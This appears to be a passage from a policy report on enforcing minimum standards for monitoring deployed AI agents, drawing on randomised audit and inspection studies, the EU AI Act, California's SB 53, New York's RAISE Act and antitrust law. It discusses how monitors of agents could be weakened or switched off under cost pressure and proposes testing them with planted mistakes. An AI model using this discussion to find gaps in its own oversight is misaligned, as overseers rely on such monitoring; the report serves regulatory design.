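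*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors often reported false readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings. The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements. Auditors had reported 7% of plants above the limit for particulates in the air, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

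This is unusually direct evidence of price competition leaving too little money to carry out a check that was still formally required. But the auditors' customers also wanted a lenient result, so low prices were only part of the cause.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
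- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

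Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little reason to improve. If a regulator of AI agents punished only the firms with the worst monitoring, firms with mediocre monitoring would probably not improve it.

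The regulator was also willing to act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants at least once. An honest audit of a deployer's monitor would achieve much less if nobody penalised a bad result.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. There is weaker evidence that the bonuses mattered, since reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped just when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. The parts also reinforce one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could take a high fee and still invent the readings.

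Gujarat's regulator approved similar reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. Hundreds of factories in the city of Surat also send the regulator live readings of their emissions. When half of a group of 344 factories joined a market that required permits for their emissions, their pollution fell by 20–30% compared with the rest. All 344 were in the live-reading programme, so the fall came from pricing pollution rather than measuring it.

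A regulator could apply the Gujarat system to AI agents by assigning auditors to deployers, paying them from a levy, and having a second auditor repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test could be easier than in Gujarat, where emissions changed between visits, because the second auditor can plant the same mistakes again. But auditors of agents would first need to agree on which mistakes to plant, whereas pollution auditors had standard instruments and a fixed list of pollutants.

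### What inspections do to safety and to firms

Enforcing rules also requires inspections, and companies often object that inspections make them lose business. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

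The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers used insurance claims instead of firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment, payroll and sales showed no significant change either, though the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 8%.

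A much larger follow-up found a smaller benefit. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a study by the same researchers of 13,251 workplaces that entered a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Serious injuries fell by about 4% at the workplaces that inspectors visited, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The inspections again had no significant effect on business.

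If that smaller estimate is right, each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries on average and cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. That excludes what firms spent on improvements, but it still looks like good value. The larger study is probably the better guide to what a national inspection programme would achieve.

Inspectors also have to choose whom to visit. According to a grant report by the Gujarat researchers, reproduced by Grantome, extra pollution inspections were costly because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. An inspector who visits once a year can also miss a lot, as the FAA did at Boeing. An AI regulator might do better by testing many deployers remotely with planted mistakes and sending inspectors only to those that fail.

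### What Europe's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on monitoring AI after deployment, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

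The Act divides the work between the provider, usually the company that builds and sells the system, and the deployer. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Article 72 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*) also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan.

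Deployers' duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A deployer must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions;
- suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents at once;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

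These duties mostly require a process, and none specifies what share of problems monitoring must catch. A provider could write instructions that make monitoring easy and cheap, and a deployer that followed them would meet much of the law's requirements. Logs kept for only the required six months would help investigate a missing overtime payment that is noticed quickly, but not a tax error that an auditor finds two years later.

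The word *effective* suggests that oversight must achieve a result, but this is hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that overseers must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An inspector can't tell from a training certificate whether they do. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act splits responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

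According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, some companies already point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. The chart is weak evidence, and the article recommends showing who the reviewer is, what they are authorised to decide, what makes them intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An inspector could use those records to check whether anyone had responded to an alert, but would still have to plant mistakes to learn whether reviewers catch them.

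The 2026 amendments moved the Act somewhat further from fixed requirements. The Commission had been due to impose a standard template for providers' monitoring plans, but will now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets providers fit the plan to their own systems but makes plans harder to compare. *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a similar change to staff training. Firms used to have to ensure that employees understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support their learning.

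The amendments also strengthened enforcement. The EU's AI Office will supervise most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities still supervise other deployers. Providers of many high-risk systems may assess their own compliance before selling them, so any outside check often comes after the sale, if at all.

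The payroll company's agent would probably not be covered by these rules, because it corrects records and does not evaluate workers. If it also scored employees' performance, the rules would apply. Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early and postpone redesigns. Replacing an agent's model might count as a significant change, but regulators will have to decide how much change is enough.

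### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of risks from using models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

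SB 53 lets each company write its own standard. A company that promises strong monitoring and doesn't deliver it can face a penalty, but it may revise the promise if it publishes the new version and explains why. This makes some erosion visible but doesn't prevent it. The law also defines an incident so narrowly that an agent underpaying thousands of workers would almost certainly not count as one.

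New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers similar companies and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these companies.

In early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues compared the three main proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

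| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Who checks | Penalty or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers in listed uses and products | Often the provider first, then national authorities or the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | The company itself; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
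| RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | New state office; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Frontier developers | New federal regulator | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Frontier developers | New federal regulator, before release | No release without approval |
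| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside the company | Government could block a model; liability to third parties |

The figure for the EU fine comes from myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight*. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. If OpenAI's monitoring adds a fifth to the cost of the computing it covers, a developer that spends $50 million a year on that computing would save $10 million a year by switching the monitoring off. The power to block a model is a much stronger threat than a fine of that size.

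The American rules also focus on the developer and the model. Approval before release can't show whether a deployer will read its alerts six months later. Evaluators who work inside a developer could see its monitors running and notice if the developer switched to a weaker one, but they would not see the payroll company's monitors. Europe's Article 26 is the only rule in the table aimed at the deployer's monitoring.

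### Agreements among companies

Companies could try to set a minimum standard themselves. If all sellers of payroll agents promised to run the same monitor, none could undercut the others by dropping it. But an agreement among competitors that raises costs, and probably prices, can break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered nearly the same argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding because it thought price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court ruled against the society and said that arguments against competition itself should go to Congress. Courts are more tolerant of joint technical standards and weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. A 2004 law also protects standards organisations from triple damages if they notify the government,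 but it does not protect the companies taking part.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to show an actual agreement between the companies, since similar public statements are not enough by themselves.

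Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An antitrust waiver broad enough to cover an agreement to slow down could also cover an agreement to keep prices high. Much of what would protect monitoring doesn't require such a broad waiver. Companies could develop a shared set of planted mistakes and a common way to calculate a detection rate, while each decided for itself how much to spend and what to charge. Buyers could then compare monitors, which would increase competition. An agreement on a minimum level of monitoring would carry more legal risk, which a law imposing the same minimum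 would avoid. Companies can lobby for such a law together because antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government.

### Outdated rules and small firms

Methods for checking agents change quickly, so a rule can end up requiring an outdated one. A legislator in 2024 might reasonably have required a person to approve every risky command. In a later Anthropic experiment, people did far worse than a classifier, so that rule would have made companies keep paying for the less effective check.

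A required detection rate avoids this problem because a company can meet it with any method. But the planted mistakes can also become outdated if agents start making different ones. Regulators would have to update the planted mistakes regularly, preferably with failures from recent incident reports. A legal threshold based on training computation can also become outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

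Rules also tend to favour large firms, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an annual audit cost $50,000, a deployer with 120,000 tasks a year would pay about 42 cents a task, more than the monitor costs. A deployer with ten million tasks would pay half a cent. Small firms might leave the market, and the remaining sellers would face less competition.

Legislators usually respond with exemptions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt smaller developers from most or all of their requirements. The EU's amendments extend a simplified form of quality management to all small and medium-sized firms. Companies slightly above that size now also face the lower of the two maximum fines.

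Exemptions reduce the burden, but small resellers with little cash are probably among the firms most likely to cut back on checks. If they are exempt, they can undercut companies that must comply, which is the problem the floor was meant to solve. Charging each deployer by the task would be better. A levy of one cent a task would cost the small deployer $1,200 a year and the large one $100,000, and could pay for testing both.
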